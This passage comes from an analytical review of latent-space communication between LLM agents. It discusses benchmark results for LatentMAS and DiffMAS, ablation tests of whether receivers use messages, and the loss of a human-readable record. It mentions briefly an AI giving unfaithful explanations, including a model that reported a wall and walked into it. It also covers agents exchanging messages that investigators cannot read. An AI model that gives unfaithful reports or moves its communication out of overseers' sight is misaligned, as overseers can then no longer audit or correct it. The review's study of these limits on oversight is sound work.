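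It is unclear how much the senders learn, because the paper describes training in two ways. The main text describes gradients that pass through all the agents. A figure caption, however, describes earlier agents that build the cache without gradient updates, while training changes only the weights added to the last agent. If the caption is correct, the last agent learns to read the senders' states, but the senders don't learn what to send.

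DiffMAS matched or beat the single model, the untrained text team and LatentMAS in all 30 comparisons. Yu and colleagues then gave a text team the same training examples to test whether the improvement came from the channel or from training. The table gives accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and OpenBookQA contains elementary ones.

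| Benchmark | Text, untrained | LatentMAS | Text, fine-tuned | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 43.4% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 84.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% | 85.8% |

On AIME 2024, DiffMAS leads the untrained text team by 26.7 points, but the lead disappears once the text team is fine-tuned too. On the other three benchmarks, DiffMAS leads the fine-tuned text team by 4.6 to 6.7 points. These leads are uncertain. Each AIME has 30 problems, so 6.7 points is two problems. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±10 points if the two results were independent samples.

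The text team was also at a disadvantage because Yu and colleagues fine-tuned its model as a single agent. The model was never trained to use a teammate's message, whereas DiffMAS was. On AIME 2025 and OpenBookQA, this fine-tuning even lowered the text team's scores. A fairer test would train the text team on its own conversations.

DiffMAS's score on AIME 2024 also varied with the number of latent steps. It scored 76.7% with 10 steps per agent but between 63.3% and 73.3% with 40, 100, 150 or 200. All four of those lower scores are below the fine-tuned text team's. Yu and colleagues conclude that short messages are enough and longer ones add noise, but the scores go up and down without a clear pattern, as they might by chance on 30 problems.

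Yu and colleagues also report that DiffMAS had a lower perplexity than LatentMAS (1.24 against 1.31) and interpret low perplexity as a sign of better calibration. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to its own output, so a team that was confidently wrong could also have low perplexity. The main results include no token counts or speeds, so they do not show how efficient DiffMAS is compared with text.

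### Whether the receiver uses the message

Zou and colleagues calculate that one latent step of Qwen3-8B could express up to 377 tokens of text, under an assumption about how the model represents information. They also prove that passing a cache has the same effect as giving the receiver its predecessor's outputs directly. Both results describe what the channel can carry and don't show what the receiver uses.

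Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the receiver in LatentMAS uses the sender's messages by replacing them. The receiver got the sender's message about the current problem, a message of similar length about a different problem, or no message. The total effect of the channel is the difference between the first and last conditions. It is the sum of the effect of receiving a message about a different problem and the further effect of receiving one about the current problem. The table gives these effects on accuracy in percentage points. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500 consists of competition problems.

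| Benchmark and model | Total effect | Message about another problem | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

With the larger model on MATH-500, a message about the wrong problem produced four fifths of the gain. The extra states may help the receiver reason without giving it any information about the problem. With the smaller model on GSM8K, the total effect was close to zero, but the receiver clearly used the message's content. The benefit of that content nearly offset the harm from adding a message. An evaluator who looked only at the final score would have misjudged both cases.

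Zhang and Emu also replaced the sender's message with one that the receiver produced itself with the same amount of computation. For the smaller model on GSM8K, this made no reliable difference, so the benefit of the right content did not depend on a second agent. The larger model scored 10 points higher on MATH-500 with the sender's message than with its own (95% interval 2.5 to 20). The MATH-500 results come from one run on 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, so the exact shares are uncertain.

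### The loss of a readable record

LatentMAS saves tokens partly by removing messages that a person could have read. When agents communicate in text, an investigator can find the first agent that made a false claim and check whether later agents added evidence or only repeated it. The investigator can also change one sentence and run the conversation again. In LatentMAS, the intermediate agents write no answers, so the log contains only the question and the final result. If the team is wrong, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the first agent made the mistake or a later one abandoned a correct idea.

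Defenders of latent channels can reply that text is not a faithful record of reasoning either. A model may write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer, or act against what it wrote, like the grid-world model that reported a wall and walked into it. This weakens the case for text as a record of what happens inside an agent, but it matters less for messages between agents. If agents exchange only text, the log contains everything the receiver got from the sender, whether or not the sender's explanation was honest. An unfaithful explanation can still persuade a teammate, but an investigator can read the words the teammate received and test how it responds to them. With a latent channel, the investigator can also save the complete message but cannot read it.

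No one appears to have published a reliable translation of these latent messages into text. Zhang and Emu define a more modest test of whether a message reveals that the sender's answer is correct, but they report no result for it.

Evaluators can check whether a receiver uses a message's content by replacing the message, which doesn't require a decoder. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) does this with a message from another task. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps the message separate from the receiver's own working text, so an evaluator can replace one without disturbing the other. These tests can show that a message changed an answer, but not which claim in the message changed it.

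LatentMAS also makes it easy to check the team's answer during a run. After each agent, an evaluator could copy the accumulated cache, add the instruction "state your current answer and how confident you are", and let the model reply in text, without disturbing the original run. The replies would show when the team's answer changed and whether its stated confidence rose without new evidence. Because the replies are the model's own reports, the evaluator should check them by replacing the messages sent just before a change. In DiffMAS, a reply from a partial cache would be less reliable, because the last agent was trained to read the complete cache.

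A system can also send a cache together with visible text, and *Beyond tokens* lists one system that does. The text would then be an incomplete record, since the receiver could act on something that only the cache contains. An evaluator could measure how much the text leaves out by keeping the text fixed and swapping the cache.

A readable record of agents' messages matters more when people can't check the result another way. If a team of agents writes a program, people can test it without knowing what the agents told each other, so a fourfold increase in speed may be worth more than readable messages. There may be no such test when the team judges uncertain evidence, and the messages are then the main way to find out whether several agents reached the same conclusion independently or one agent convinced the rest.
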